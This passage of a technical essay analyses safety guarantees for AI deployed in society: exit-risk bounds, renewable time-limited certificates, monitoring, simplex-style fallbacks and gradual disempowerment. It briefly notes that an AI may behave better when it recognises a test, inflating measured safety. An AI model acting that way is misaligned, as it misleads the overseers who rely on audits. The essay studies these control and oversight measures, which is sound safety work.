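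The method first computes a robustly invariant region. It then finds a score that has at least a 97% chance of rising by a fixed factor at each step until the point enters the region. If this takes at most K steps, the point reaches the region and stays safe for ever with probability at least 0.97ᴷ. For one starting point outside the region, K is 2 and the guarantee is 94%. The risk stops accumulating once the point is inside the region, whereas an earlier method without such a region has to multiply by 0.97 at every step, so its guarantee falls to about 5% after 100 steps.

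Gao and colleagues also start from a strict region when they compute infinite-horizon guarantees for continuous quantities. For a finite horizon they use a grid, but the grid's error bound grows with every step, so this method gives no guarantee over an infinite horizon.

### Adding up the yearly risks

Let h_t be the chance that society leaves the safe set in year t, given that it has stayed inside until then. The chance of surviving T years is

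(1 − h₁)(1 − h₂) … (1 − h_T).

If the risk of leaving the safe region is 0.1% every year, the chance of staying inside is about 90% after 100 years and 37% after 1,000. With any constant positive risk, this chance approaches zero over time. As long as no single year's risk is 100%, the chance of staying inside forever is positive exactly when the yearly risks have a finite sum.

A falling risk may or may not meet this condition. The table compares three societies that all start with a risk of 0.1% a year. In the second, the risk falls in proportion to 100/(100 + t), so it is half its initial value after one century and a third after two. In the third, the risk falls by 1% of its current value every year.

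| Years survived | Constant risk | Risk falls as 100/(100 + t) | Risk falls 1% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 93% | 94% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 79% | 90% |
| 1,000,000 | Practically 0 | 40% | 90% |
| For ever | 0 | 0 | 90% |

The third society's risks add up to about 10%, however long it lasts. The second society's risks also approach zero, but their sum grows without limit. An operator who renews a safety certificate every year would likewise have to divide a finite total risk among all the renewals.

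The third society has a 90% chance of lasting for ever despite a positive risk in every year. This is consistent with the theorem, which assumes unchanging dynamics, because this society's dynamics become safer each year. If the risk falls because some quantity such as knowledge keeps growing, an analyst could make the dynamics fixed again by adding that quantity to the state. But the safe set would then be unbounded, which the theorem also excludes. Every level of knowledge would give some chance of lasting for ever, but no level would give the highest chance, so the proof's first step would fail.

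The analyst could instead add the risk h to the state, with the fixed rule that h shrinks by 1% a year. The range of h is bounded and includes h = 0, where society can never leave the safe set. The safe states with h = 0 therefore form a strictly invariant region, which the society approaches but never reaches. The second society approaches the same region too slowly to have any chance of surviving for ever.

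This route therefore leads to permanent safety only if risk keeps falling fast enough forever. Better institutions and technology may well reduce some risks over a century or two. But to justify assuming that the decline will continue forever, someone would have to show that no new source of risk will ever stop it, which is as hard as justifying a permanent bound on disturbances.

### Bounding the risk over a fixed period

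Over a finite period, an analyst can bound the exit probability without an invariant region and without simulating every path. She needs a score B(x), often called a barrier function, with three properties. It is never negative, it is at least 1 everywhere outside the safe set, and from any safe state its expected value rises by at most c per step:

average of B(next state) ≤ B(x) + c.

To derive the bound, imagine freezing the system at the moment it first leaves the safe set. The frozen score then stays constant, so its average after N steps is at most B(x₀) + cN. Every path that has left by then has a score of at least 1, and every other path has a score of at least 0. The average is therefore at least as large as the share of paths that have left, which gives

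exit probability by step N ≤ B(x₀) + cN.

Suppose unrest starts at 0.3 and the disturbances are normally distributed with mean zero and standard deviation 0.067. No invariant region exists, because the disturbances have no upper limit. The analyst counts anything beyond |x| = 3 as a failure and chooses the score B(x) = x²/9, which starts at 0.01. Within this range, a government that cancels as much unrest as possible never increases |x| by its own action, so only the variance of the disturbances raises the average score, by 0.0045/9 = 0.0005 per step.

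The exit probability is then at most 6% at 100 steps and 51% at 1,000. From step 1,980, the bound is uninformative because it is 100% or more.

The real risk in this example is still tiny at that point, and a better score gives a much tighter bound. If the analyst counts anything beyond |x| = 2 as a failure and uses B(x) = (x/2)⁴, the starting score is about 0.0005 and c is about 0.0000038. The bound is then 0.09% at 100 steps and 0.8% at 1,980, and reaches 100% only at about step 263,000. Before concluding from a weak bound that the plan is dangerous, an assessor should therefore ask whether the analyst has tried other scores.

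For any positive c, the bound eventually becomes uninformative. *Time-Varying Reach-Avoid Control Certificates for Stochastic Systems* (Mazouz, Laurenti and Lahijanian, 2026) describes the same accumulation in a related method for bounding the probability of reaching a target safely. The method allows a small error at each step to make the certificate easier to compute, then subtracts the sum of these errors from the guaranteed probability. For an unlimited horizon, the allowed errors have to fall to zero.

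If c is zero, the bound is B(x₀) for every N. But under the assumptions of Wu and colleagues, a starting score below 1 would then imply a positive probability of staying safe forever, so such a score is possible only if the safe set contains an invariant region.

The bound also depends on the disturbances behaving as assumed. If their standard deviation is twice as large, c in the first calculation becomes 0.002 and the bound at 100 steps rises from 6% to 21%. If the disturbances all push in the same direction, as a hostile group's would, the score can rise much faster than c.

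### Where the probabilities would come from

Wu and colleagues assume that disturbances can be sampled many times, as an engineer can measure the noise in a sensor thousands of times. Their formula requires about 1,500 independent samples if the score has 15 adjustable coefficients, the allowed failure rate is 3% per step and the required confidence is 99.9%. If each step is a year, collecting these samples from a society would take about 1,500 years, and the disturbances would have to be independent and follow the same distribution throughout.

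Eighty years without the use of a nuclear weapon in war put only a weak upper limit on the yearly risk. Showing with 95% confidence that an annual risk is below 0.1% would take about 3,000 years without the event. Two hundred countries provide 3,000 country-years in fifteen years, but their risks aren't independent, and a record of national crises is weak evidence about the risk of a worldwide one. If the event would leave nobody to record it, the lack of past events may be even weaker evidence, though philosophers disagree about how much weaker.

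Engineers estimate the risk of unprecedented accidents by breaking them into steps with known failure rates. Even for machines, the results can differ widely. When the physicist Richard Feynman investigated the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, he found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100, while management put it at 1 in 100,000. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 flights. For a social collapse, analysts would also have to guess most of the steps and how strongly they depend on each other.

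The remaining source is judgement. In a 2022 tournament organised by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding forecasting record) gave 1%. If the yearly risk is constant, these figures imply about a 45% and an 88% chance, respectively, of surviving 1,000 years. Months of discussion did little to narrow the gap between the two groups. Nobody can score such forecasts in time to learn which group was more accurate. Extinction is also only one way to leave a safe set.

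Imprecise probability is one response to this difficulty. The analyst states a range of probabilities, or a set of probability distributions, instead of a single number, and requires the guarantee to hold for all of them. Dalrymple and colleagues propose world models that use sets of distributions in this way. The statistician Peter Walley developed the theory in 1991 and later proposed a simple rule for limited data. After n trials without an event, the rule puts the chance of the event at the next trial between 0 and s/(n + s), where s is a caution setting, usually 1 or 2. With s = 2, the same eighty-year nuclear record gives a range of 0 to 2.4% a year. If the upper value applied every year, the chance of at least one nuclear use in 25 years would be about 46%.

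The barrier bound is easy to adapt, because c only has to cover the least favourable distribution in the set. If the variance of the disturbances in the first calculation could be anything from 0.0045 to 0.009, c becomes 0.001 and the bound at 100 steps is 11%. Reporting 11% is more honest than choosing one variance and reporting 6%.

Some statisticians object that a range discards information, because a decision-maker who thinks the lower variance is much more likely could use that belief to weight an average over the possibilities. Averaging makes sense for choosing between plans, but the weights are as hard to justify as the original probabilities. A range needs no weights, but someone still has to justify its endpoints, and the true value may lie outside it, as METR's later growth estimate did.

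A wider range of distributions also makes the guarantee weaker. If the range includes a distribution that always produces the worst disturbance, a guarantee that holds with positive probability for every distribution must also hold for that one, which makes the requirement as strict as robust invariance.

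## Issuing certificates for limited periods and renewing them

Someone who can't justify a probability of lasting safety can instead seek a guarantee for the coming year, then another for the year after. Dalrymple and colleagues propose this as an alternative to deploying an AI with no end date. The AI operates for a fixed period, and unless it passes verification again by the end, it shuts down or moves to a safe mode. During the period, a monitor checks for signs that the world model is wrong. Some systems, such as self-driving cars, also need a trustworthy backup controller because switching them off in motion would be dangerous.

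A shorter horizon makes each verification easier, since forecast errors have less time to grow and the dynamics have less time to change. But society has to stay safe for much longer than one certificate lasts, so the proposal's value depends on what a long series of certificates can guarantee as a whole.

### What a renewal must show

Let ε be the total risk that people will accept, and ε_k the share of it for period k. Each renewal must show three things:

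1. Given everything that has happened so far, the chance of leaving the safe set during period k is at most ε_k.
2. If the state stays in the safe set, the period ends in a state from which the operator can renew the certificate or a fallback can take over safely.
3. The shares for all periods, including future ones, add up to at most ε.

The chance that at least one of several events happens is never more than the sum of their chances. If all three conditions hold at every renewal, the chance of ever leaving the safe set is therefore at most ε. (If the operator switches to the fallback, its risk has to fit within the budget too.)

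The second condition is included because a system can stay safe for a whole period and still end it in a state that could lead out of the safe set. In the one-number system, a start at x = 4 passed a four-step check but could lead out of the safe set at the fifth step. The third condition is included because small risks add up.

### Dividing the risk among periods

If each period carries a 1% risk of failure, the chance of at least one failure over 50 independent periods is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39.5%. If the periods aren't independent, this figure is still an upper limit, provided the risk in each period is at most 1% given everything that happened before. Renewing monthly instead of yearly doesn't by itself lower the total risk. A risk of 1% a year is about 0.084% a month, and 600 such months again give 39.5%. More frequent renewal helps only if a review finds a problem in time for someone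 to act on it.

To keep the total under 1% for ever, later periods must receive ever smaller shares. One convenient rule gives period k a share of

1%/(k(k + 1)).

Because 1/(k(k + 1)) equals 1/k − 1/(k + 1), most terms cancel in the sum. The total risk allowed over the first n periods is 1% × (1 − 1/(n + 1)), which is always below 1%. The first period may carry a risk of 0.5%, the tenth about 0.009% and the hundredth about 0.0001%.

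No historical record could support such figures. Showing with 95% confidence that the risk is below one in a million per period would take about three million independent periods without a failure. Even showing that it is below 0.5%, the figure for the first period, would take about 600.

The operator would need an argument about how the safeguards work. Dalrymple and colleagues describe one from safety engineering. If two redundant components fail independently, each with probability at most 1/n, then both fail with probability at most 1/n². Two safeguards that each fail once in 1,000 periods would then fail together once in a million. But if a common cause disables both once in 10,000 periods, joint failure is about a hundred times more likely. The estimate must also cover mistakes in the world model. If there is a one in 1,000 chance that the model is wrong in a way that would let society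 fail during the period, no proof based on that model can reduce the risk to one in a million.

An operator who plans for only 50 periods has an easier task, because each period can carry a risk of 0.02%. Inside a robustly invariant region, the risk in every period is zero for as long as the model holds.

### Risk of failure and risk of a false certificate

A certificate based on test data may also be false. Suppose an inspector tests n independent cases, finds no failures and certifies a failure rate below 5%. If the rate is really 5% or more, the chance of finding no failures is at most 0.95ⁿ. With 90 cases this is about 1%, and with 270 it is about one in a million. Making a false certificate 10,000 times less likely therefore takes only three times as much data. Certifying a failure rate 10,000 times lower, with the original 1% chance of error, would take about 920,000 cases, which is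 roughly 10,000 times as much data.

Dividing a fixed error budget among successive tests limits the chance of ever issuing a false certificate. Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, consider an operator who repeatedly replaces a working AI policy with new ones trained in simulation. They test each candidate on data from the policy already in use, before the candidate acts. If every test had the same error level, the limit on the total error would eventually exceed 100%, so they give the kth test 1/(k(k + 1)) of the budget.

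They also recover some of the error budget by passing the error level of a test on to the next one when a candidate passes. This is valid because the budget limits the chance of at least one unsafe deployment. A correct pass uses none of the budget, and after a wrong pass an unsafe deployment has already happened, so later mistakes can't raise that chance. In an unbroken run of passes, their formulas let the error level rise towards about 64% of the whole budget instead of shrinking to zero. Society's risk of failure can't be recovered this way. A country that survives a year with a 1% risk has still run that risk, and the next year's risk adds to it.

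deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, compares ways to spend an error budget when an AI system is withdrawn and re-enters use many times. Halving the error level each time keeps the total within the budget but eventually blocks good systems. Suppose an audit covers 300 cases, the highest acceptable failure rate is 5%, and the total error budget is also 5%. From the eighteenth re-entry, even an audit without a single failure can't earn a certificate. Under the 1/(k(k + 1)) rule, this point comes after the 490th, and a slightly larger audit would postpone it.

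Using the full 5% error budget at every re-entry, which deVadoss describes as the usual practice, gives no overall guarantee. A system just bad enough to be unacceptable could have a 92% chance of passing at least once in 50 attempts. Another method, alpha-investing, restores some of the budget with each certification. It roughly limits the share of certified systems that are unacceptable, which deVadoss says is arguably what a regulator cares about. That may suit a regulator overseeing thousands of small deployments, but for a whole society a single false certificate could cause an irreversible failure.

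### Certifying a system while it runs

An analyst who checks ordinary test results after every observation and stops at the first favourable one will certify too many unsafe systems. E-values avoid this problem. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes an e-value as the winnings of someone who bets against a hypothesis in a game that is fair if the hypothesis is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the hypothesis.

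Trakas, Mirzaeedodangeh and Lindemann (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Certification of Robustness Margins for Safe Control via E-Values*, give an example in which a bettor bets against the hypothesis that a robot ends up closer to an obstacle than predicted at least 10% of the time. The bettor starts with 1 unit, which is multiplied by 1.05 after each step where this doesn't happen and by 0.55 after each step where it does. If the hypothesis is true, the bettor's total doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The analyst can therefore watch continuously and reject the hypothesis as soon as the total reaches 20. This takes 62 steps if the robot never ends up closer than predicted, and each time it does, the loss wipes out the gains from about twelve other steps.

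Their robot begins with a safety margin that its designers know to be large enough, then adopts smaller margins as tests certify them. A certificate shows only that the risk was low at some point during the test. To rely on it later, the robot needs a bound on how much the risk may have risen since then as its position, its actions and the disturbances changed. When that bound becomes too large, the certificate no longer supports the smaller margin, and the robot returns to its original margin unless it has another valid certificate. New tests start at regular intervals so that their certificates can replace old ones.

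Within a single test, the threshold stays the same however often anyone looks, as *E-values for Adaptive Clinical Trials* (2026) explains. Starting more tests does create more chances for error, because each begins with a new unit to bet. Trakas and colleagues therefore divide the total error δ among them, giving test r a share of

δ/(2.11 × (r + 1) × ln²(r + 1)).

The hundredth test gets about 1/4,500 of the total, compared with 1/10,100 under the simpler rule.

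With probability at least 1 − δ, the chance of exceeding the margin then stays at or below a chosen limit, α₀, at every step for ever. But even a small chance at each step accumulates. Over a finite horizon of T steps, Trakas and colleagues prove that

chance of leaving the safe set ≤ δ + 1 − (1 − α₀)^(T − n₀).

Here n₀ is the number of initial steps in which no certificate is possible and the robot uses its cautious margin. With δ = 1% and α₀ = 0.1%, the bound is 10.5% a hundred steps after n₀ and 64% after a thousand. In the maze simulations, α₀ was 30%, and with δ = 20% the bound reaches 100% within five steps after n₀. The actual collision risk may be far lower, since the robot can exceed its margin without hitting anything.

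Online conformal prediction, an alternative method, adjusts the margin after each error so that the robot exceeds it at the intended rate on average over time. Periods of high risk can then balance periods of low risk. In 200 simulated runs through the maze, two such methods let the risk rise above 30% at some point in 99.5% and 65.5% of runs, while the e-value controllers never did. Averages are particularly misleading when harm is irreversible. A society that faces no risk for 99 years and certain collapse in the hundredth has an average yearly risk of 1%.

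The robot gained more from its certificates when Trakas and colleagues could bound changes in risk more tightly. At one setting, their most refined bounds reduced the average margin by 48%, and their crudest by only 3%. The method requires a cautious policy already known to be safe and a bound on how quickly the risk can change, and an analyst of society would have trouble obtaining either.

### Combining different scenarios

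Periods can differ greatly, and nobody may know their order in advance. Watson, Alur and colleagues (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, prove a rule for this case. It needs a starting condition, φ, with two properties. Whichever scenario comes next, the chance of failure is at most ε, and if no failure occurs, φ holds again at the end. The chance of failure over k scenarios, in any order, is then at most

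1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ.

The condition φ limits the probabilities of the possible starting states. It must hold again after each scenario, so it serves the same purpose as the second renewal condition.

Watson and colleagues apply the rule to a plane that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. Its neural network estimated the plane's heading correctly in 91% of bright images but only 54% of dark ones. For bright scenarios alone, they found a suitable φ with ε = 1%. For any mixture of bright and dark, ε was 30.6%, so the bound reaches 84% after five scenarios. They had to search for φ. Candidates with failure limits of 27% to 30% in the dark didn't work, because a scenario that started within the limit didn't always end within the limit for the next one.

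In a simulated car race, ε was 13% for any mixture of right turns and straights, and 74% once left turns were included. The bounds aren't tight and the models are coarse, so Watson and colleagues advise against taking such high figures at face value. On straights alone, ε was zero, and the bound stays at zero for a track of any length. In that case, the starting states that φ allows form an invariant region, at least as measured at the end of each segment.

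For society, the scenarios might include booms, recessions, epidemics and wars. The analyst would need enough data to bound the risk in each, and the guarantee would fail if something happened that wasn't on her list.

### Choosing the length of a period

The verifier's speed sets the shortest workable period. If each check takes six months, a single team can't renew a certificate every three months. The longest period depends on how quickly forecasts become unreliable.

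In the unrest example, a forecast that starts with a measurement error of 0.1 remains useful for 11 steps, and the measurements take three steps to compile. If verification takes v steps, the certificate can last at most 8 − v steps. But a single team needs at least v steps to prepare the next one. If v is 4, the period must be exactly four steps, and if v is 5, no period works. Several teams could work in parallel and issue certificates more often, but each certificate would still rely on measurements that were 3 + v steps old when it took effect.

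Even a period that suits the verifier and the forecasts may be too short to reveal slow harm. Suppose an AI takes over much of the work of local officials, so fewer young people learn the job. Each year of its use reduces the government's strongest push against unrest by 0.01, but only ten years later, when those people would have taken charge. The push starts at 0.3, the strongest disturbance is 0.1, and a review takes place at the end of every year.

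At each of the first ten reviews, the government is at full strength, the calculated safe limit is 2 and the certificate is renewed. In year 11 the push falls to 0.29, and the AI is stopped at the eleventh review. Ten more losses are already on their way, so the push keeps falling until year 21, when it reaches 0.19 and the safe limit is only 0.9.

If the eleventh review is based only on the government's present strength, the limit on unrest is 1.9. Working backwards through the coming losses gives a limit of 1.22. A country with unrest at 1.5 is therefore already outside the safe region when the first sign of harm appears, even though it has passed ten reviews. Under the worst disturbance and with the government's full effort, unrest falls for four more years, to 1.42, before it starts to rise. The country leaves the safe set in year 40, 29 years after the AI stopped.

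The reviews failed because the reviewers left out part of the state, the previous ten years of AI use. If they had counted the pending losses, they would have found after five years that the limit was heading for 1.5, and could have stopped the AI then. But they would have needed to know about the effect before anyone could observe it. A pilot that ran ten years ahead of wider use could reveal the effect, but few operators would wait that long. Similar delays occur in reality. Britain banned the last types of asbestos in 1999, yet yearly deaths from mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes, rose for more than a decade afterwards.

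### Periodic review in practice

Nuclear regulators have long experience with renewals. The International Atomic Energy Agency recommends a full safety review of each plant about every ten years, and European Union law requires one at least that often. Reviewers check the plant against both current standards and those that applied when it was built, and consider ageing and experience from other plants. Inspections and incident reports cover the years in between. Ten years seems reasonable for equipment that ages in ways engineers understand well, but society can change much faster.

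Under Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, the AI would stop if nobody had renewed its certificate. In the United States, by contrast, a nuclear plant whose owner applies for renewal early enough can keep running after its licence expires, until the regulator decides. The second reactor at Indian Point, near New York City, ran this way from 2013 to 2018.

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In 2015 Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed dynamic safety cases, which link the argument's claims to operating data and are updated throughout the system's life rather than on a fixed timetable. A review can start as soon as the data contradict a claim. But operating data can't reveal a problem that nobody chose to measure, so a certificate should still have a final expiry date.

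AI developers work on shorter timetables. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes risk reports every few months under the policy it adopted in 2026. This suits systems that change quickly, but a duty to report is weaker than a certificate that expires, because a late report doesn't by itself stop the AI. Developers have also begun to prepare safety cases for training, which can be dangerous before anyone releases the model. These safety cases are harder to keep valid because training constantly changes the model. deVadoss argues that a certificate applies only to a fixed configuration of the model, its instructions and its tools. A training safety case must therefore cover every version the run might produce, or developers must renew it at intervals during the run.

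### Pressure to renew and shared mistakes

Refusing a renewal becomes more disruptive as people come to depend on the AI. Firms abandon the alternatives, and workers lose the skills to take over. Under the 1/(k(k + 1)) rule, the acceptable risk at the twentieth renewal is 210 times smaller than at the first, so the reviewers have to apply a much stricter standard when enforcing it would be most disruptive.

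Operators can also influence the evidence by exaggerating the share of easy cases when they tell the auditor how people will use the AI. deVadoss shows that a penalty based on actual use can limit the exaggeration, but in general no finite penalty removes it. The AI may also behave better when it recognises a test. If it normally fails in 10% of cases, recognises half of the test cases and fails 90% less often on those, the measured failure rate is only 5.5%.

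deVadoss's answer is to choose audit cases at random from real use, record the choice in sealed form beforehand and have someone independent judge the results afterwards. So far only synthetic data support these proposals. They would also work better for common, minor failures than for a social collapse, which an auditor can't sample repeatedly.

Monitoring between renewals can instead lead to stopping the AI too often. *When the Martingale Never Stops Firing* (2026) reports that responses triggered by automatic alarms on real streams of forecasts did damage, while the measured benefit came from a part of the system without a statistical guarantee. Another type of detector raised alarms in all 135 runs at every threshold tested, and none of the methods discussed limits the harm from responding to a false alarm. If stopping the AI is expensive, operators may learn to ignore the monitor after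 repeated false alarms. But deVadoss points out that counting only the AI's failures creates a bias towards stopping it, because stopping then looks like an improvement however badly or expensively people manage without it.

Reviews may also share the same mistake. Suppose each review has a 90% chance of detecting a dangerous flaw. Three independent reviews would miss only 0.1% of flaws. But if 5% of flaws lie in a world model that all three reviews use, and none can detect them, the reviews miss about 5.1%. Shared mistakes don't always increase the overall risk. If a single error with a 1% chance of occurring affects all 50 periods, the chance of any failure is about 1%, compared with 39.5% if each period had an independent 1% chance of error. But if the shared error is present, all 50 reviews approve the AI, and the later ones add no protection.

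In February 2011, Japanese regulators approved another ten years of operation for the oldest reactor at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant. About a month later, a tsunami about 14 metres high struck the plant, whose defences were designed for waves of about 6 metres. Regulators would also have approved the reactor in annual reviews if they had assumed the same wave height. The plant's operator had calculated in 2008 that waves of more than 15 metres were possible, but it had not strengthened the defences.

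## Making sure each period ends in a recoverable state

Each renewal has to show that the period will end in a state from which another certificate is possible or a fallback can take over. Engineers have a design that enforces this at every step. In her reply to critics of guaranteed safe AI, Nora Ammann relies on this design to argue that short-horizon checks can be enough.

### How the simplex architecture works

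Engineers call the design the simplex architecture, and *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) dates it to about twenty years earlier. An advanced controller, which may be too complicated to verify, normally runs the system. A simpler baseline controller, the fallback, is designed only to keep the system safe. A decision module monitors the state and switches control to the fallback while recovery is still possible. In the original design, engineers have to prove beforehand that the fallback is safe, which is hard when the dynamics are nonlinear.

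Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, remove that requirement. In their version neither controller needs a proof, and each step runs as follows:

1. The advanced controller proposes an action.
2. The fallback proposes a plan that starts with this action and then brings the system to safety.
3. The decision module checks the whole plan against a world model. It accepts the plan only if every state along the way is safe, under every disturbance, even when the last command repeats for ever. Such a plan is "permanently safe".
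4. If the plan passes, the module stores it and carries out its first action. If the plan fails, or the check takes too long, the module carries out the next command of the plan it stored earlier.

If the system starts with a permanently safe plan and the module accepts only permanently safe plans, the system stays safe whatever the two controllers do. The proof is by induction, much like the one for recursive feasibility. After the system carries out the first command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan.

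In simulations of three F-16s on crossing paths, neural networks designed to prevent collisions let two of the aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. When the decision module checked the same networks' plans, the closest approach was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. In a simulation of fifteen aircraft, with 240 state variables in total, they stayed at least 1,500.5 feet apart. The module can handle far more variables than any grid could because it checks one plan at a time and never computes the whole safe region.

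Ammann writes that while the advanced controller runs, the verifier only has to show that the system will still be recoverable about two steps from now, because if the system won't be, the fallback can take over at the next step. She concludes that guaranteed safe AI would lose little even if trustworthy guarantees were feasible only over short horizons.

A two-step check of this kind needs a map of the recoverable states, computed in advance. The black-box version needs no map, but its checks are longer because each one must follow the backup plan to its end and then include an argument that the system can stay there.

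### The fallback needs an invariant region too

Let K be the set of states from which the fallback keeps the system safe forever, whatever the disturbances. K is a robustly invariant region, for the same reason that any permanent worst-case guarantee requires one. If no such region exists, K is empty and the system has no recoverable state to start from.

So the short check works because someone has already shown that the fallback stays safe forever. Mehmood and colleagues acknowledge this, and list computing an invariant set as one way to show that a plan is permanently safe. For their aircraft, they instead use the geometric argument that planes that fly straight and are already moving apart will not collide later.

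Moving the requirement from the AI to the fallback still helps. Suppose that in the unrest example an AI directs measures with a push of up to 0.3, while officials working without it can manage only 0.2. The region in which the officials can keep unrest has its edge at c, where 1.1c − 0.2 + 0.1 = c, so c = 1. A decision module can then let the AI do anything that keeps the next state within |x| ≤ 1 under every disturbance. When unrest is between 0 and about 0.55, that includes every action the AI has, even pushing unrest up at full force. At 1, the AI must push down by at least 0.2, as the officials would. This doesn't require anyone to understand the AI, but it restricts society to |x| ≤ 1, when the AI could have kept it within the larger region |x| ≤ 2.

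The gain disappears if "recoverable" means only that the fallback could keep society safe for a while. A module that checked only whether the officials could keep unrest within the safe set, |x| ≤ 5, for four more steps would approve states up to about 3.7. From a state that high, the officials would eventually fail even if every disturbance helped them.

The unrest example also shows that a fixed list of commands isn't always enough. If two runs of the same plan meet different disturbances, the gap between them grows by 10% per step, so no fixed plan is permanently safe. The fallback has to be someone who watches what happens and responds to it.

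### What a society would fall back on

Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car should pull over to the side of the road and stop, and that a drone should fly to the nearest emergency landing site. Engineers can rehearse both manoeuvres thousands of times, and a parked car will stay where it is. Fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, so the researchers suggest flying them in circles that don't cross, to give people time to intervene. The circles are safe indefinitely in their simulation, which doesn't model fuel, but with real aircraft somebody would have to resolve the conflict before the fuel ran out.

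A society can't stop safely the way a car can pull over, and nobody outside it will intervene. If an AI that helped to run it stopped, the fallback would be ministries, hospitals, courts and firms working without the AI. People ran all of these without AI until recently, which is some evidence that the fallback would work. But their staff practised the work every day, and the economy had not yet reorganised around AI.

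A decision module also couldn't test the institutions' plan by simulating it, because that requires an accurate model of the system. Mehmood and colleagues don't consider this assumption overly burdensome, since it is also standard in conventional control theory. It is a fair assumption for aircraft, but for a society it is the one most in doubt.

The design also requires every command to pass through the decision module. An AI that advises thousands of officials and companies has no single channel that the module could close, and switching off the AI doesn't undo what people have already done on its advice.

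### When stopping is the dangerous act

Dalrymple and colleagues propose that an AI shut down or move to a safe mode when its certificate lapses. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight away, shows why shutting down can be very different from moving to a safe mode. Greenhouse gases would keep accumulating during the artificial cooling, and their warming would arrive quickly if the cooling ended.

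In *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013) compared 11 climate models on this question. In every model, carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year, and for 50 years gradual dimming of the sun offset its effect. The dimming then ended abruptly, and the simulation ran for another 20 years.

At year 50, warming since pre-industrial times averaged 0.12°C across the models, compared with 1.33°C in runs without geoengineering. After the dimming stopped, the gap between the two sets of runs shrank by about 63% every 6.3 years. In the first decade after that stop, the planet warmed on average 4.1 times as fast as it did over the 70 years of the runs without geoengineering, with a range of 2.4 to 7 times across models. Rainfall increased 6.9 times as fast, and Arctic sea ice shrank 4.3 times as fast in the five models with usable data. The effect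 on plant growth varied between models.

Jones and colleagues stress that this is an idealised experiment rather than a forecast. The exact multiples depend on how much cooling was in place and how suddenly it ended. *What is termination shock*, an explainer from the sunlight-reflection information service SRM360, notes that ending a deployment that cooled the planet by only a few tenths of a degree would not cause dramatic warming, but that temperatures would rebound over about a decade if a large one ended. SRM360's graphic, *Termination shock*, adds that restarting deployment within a few months could avoid the rapid warming.

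For a scheme to be recoverable, these results roughly require either that the cooling stay small enough for people to live with its sudden end or that a second operator be able to resume it within months. Operators could also phase it out slowly, but removing the 1.2°C of cooling in the model experiment while adding no more than 0.2°C of warming per decade would take 60 years. CleanTechnica's *Termination Shock* (2026) reports a warning from four climate scientists, including Michael Mann and Valérie Masson-Delmotte, that geoengineering, once begun, would have to continue for a century or more.

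An AI in charge of such a scheme could pass every annual review that checked only temperature while the masked warming grew. The state would also have to include how much warming the scheme was masking, because two worlds at the same temperature can warm very differently once the cooling stops.

### Losing the ability to recover gradually

A society could also become unable to function without AI even if no one plans it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how this might happen without any AI seizing power or even disobeying. The paper, which Ammann co-wrote, thus describes how the fallback she relies on elsewhere could fail.

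The paper starts from the claim that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people. Voters and customers exert some control deliberately, but much of the rest comes from dependence. Firms need workers, governments need taxpayers, and even a dictator needs soldiers who might refuse an order. As AI becomes better and cheaper at this work, institutions can manage without people and have less incentive to look after them. The paper compares this to states funded by oil, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens because they don't depend on taxing them.

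Competition drives each step. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions loses business to one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. The skills needed as a fallback may disappear even before the AI arrives, because neither firms nor students want to invest in abilities that they expect machines to replace. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment.

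Repairs in one area can also weaken another. If a government taxes AI profits to support people who have lost their jobs, it protects their incomes but leaves them dependent on a state that no longer needs them. Each AI system may do what its operators asked, so a verifier who checked the systems one at a time would find nothing wrong. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes the general pattern as small disruptions that wear down resilience until a critical event causes a catastrophe.

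The unrest example can show the same decline. Suppose the AI keeps unrest within 0.1, the tightest bound possible given the disturbances, while the officials' strongest push starts at 0.2 and falls by 0.01 a year for lack of practice. The most unrest they could contain without the AI falls from 1 to 0.5 after five years and 0.1 after nine. After ten years they have no invariant region, though unrest is still as low as ever at each annual review. An endless guarantee is possible only if training stops the decline before the officials' push falls below 0.11.

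Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that gradual scenarios of this kind leave out most of what societies do when technology threatens them. He examines the scenario by Kulveit and colleagues and a similar one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that feedback in both only makes matters worse and that the people in them don't reinterpret their situation, organise or fight back. He considers this a form of technological determinism, the view that technology develops by its own logic and society adjusts. Citing military history and following the historian Alex Roland, he argues that an invention makes new actions possible but people decide whether to take them.

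The criticism is fair when applied to forecasting. Kulveit and colleagues ask whether people would notice and stop the process, but their answer, that economic power would bring political and cultural influence, describes a tendency without showing that it would overcome resistance. They also say that intervention is still possible, but for a safety guarantee, an analyst would have to show that resistance will come before the ability to recover is lost, and that it will succeed.

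Jedlička expects AI to bring serious social conflict, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist, because people will act on what they believe is coming. Conflict might halt the decline that Kulveit and colleagues fear, but it could also take society out of the safe set in a different way. For a region to be safe, society would have to stay inside it despite both the decline and the conflict.

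### Safety filters for AI systems

Some researchers are building the simplex idea into AI systems themselves. In their human-AI game, Bajcsy and Fisac score each situation z by

V(z) is the smallest safety margin ever reached from z if the AI acts as well as possible and the user acts as badly as the bound allows.

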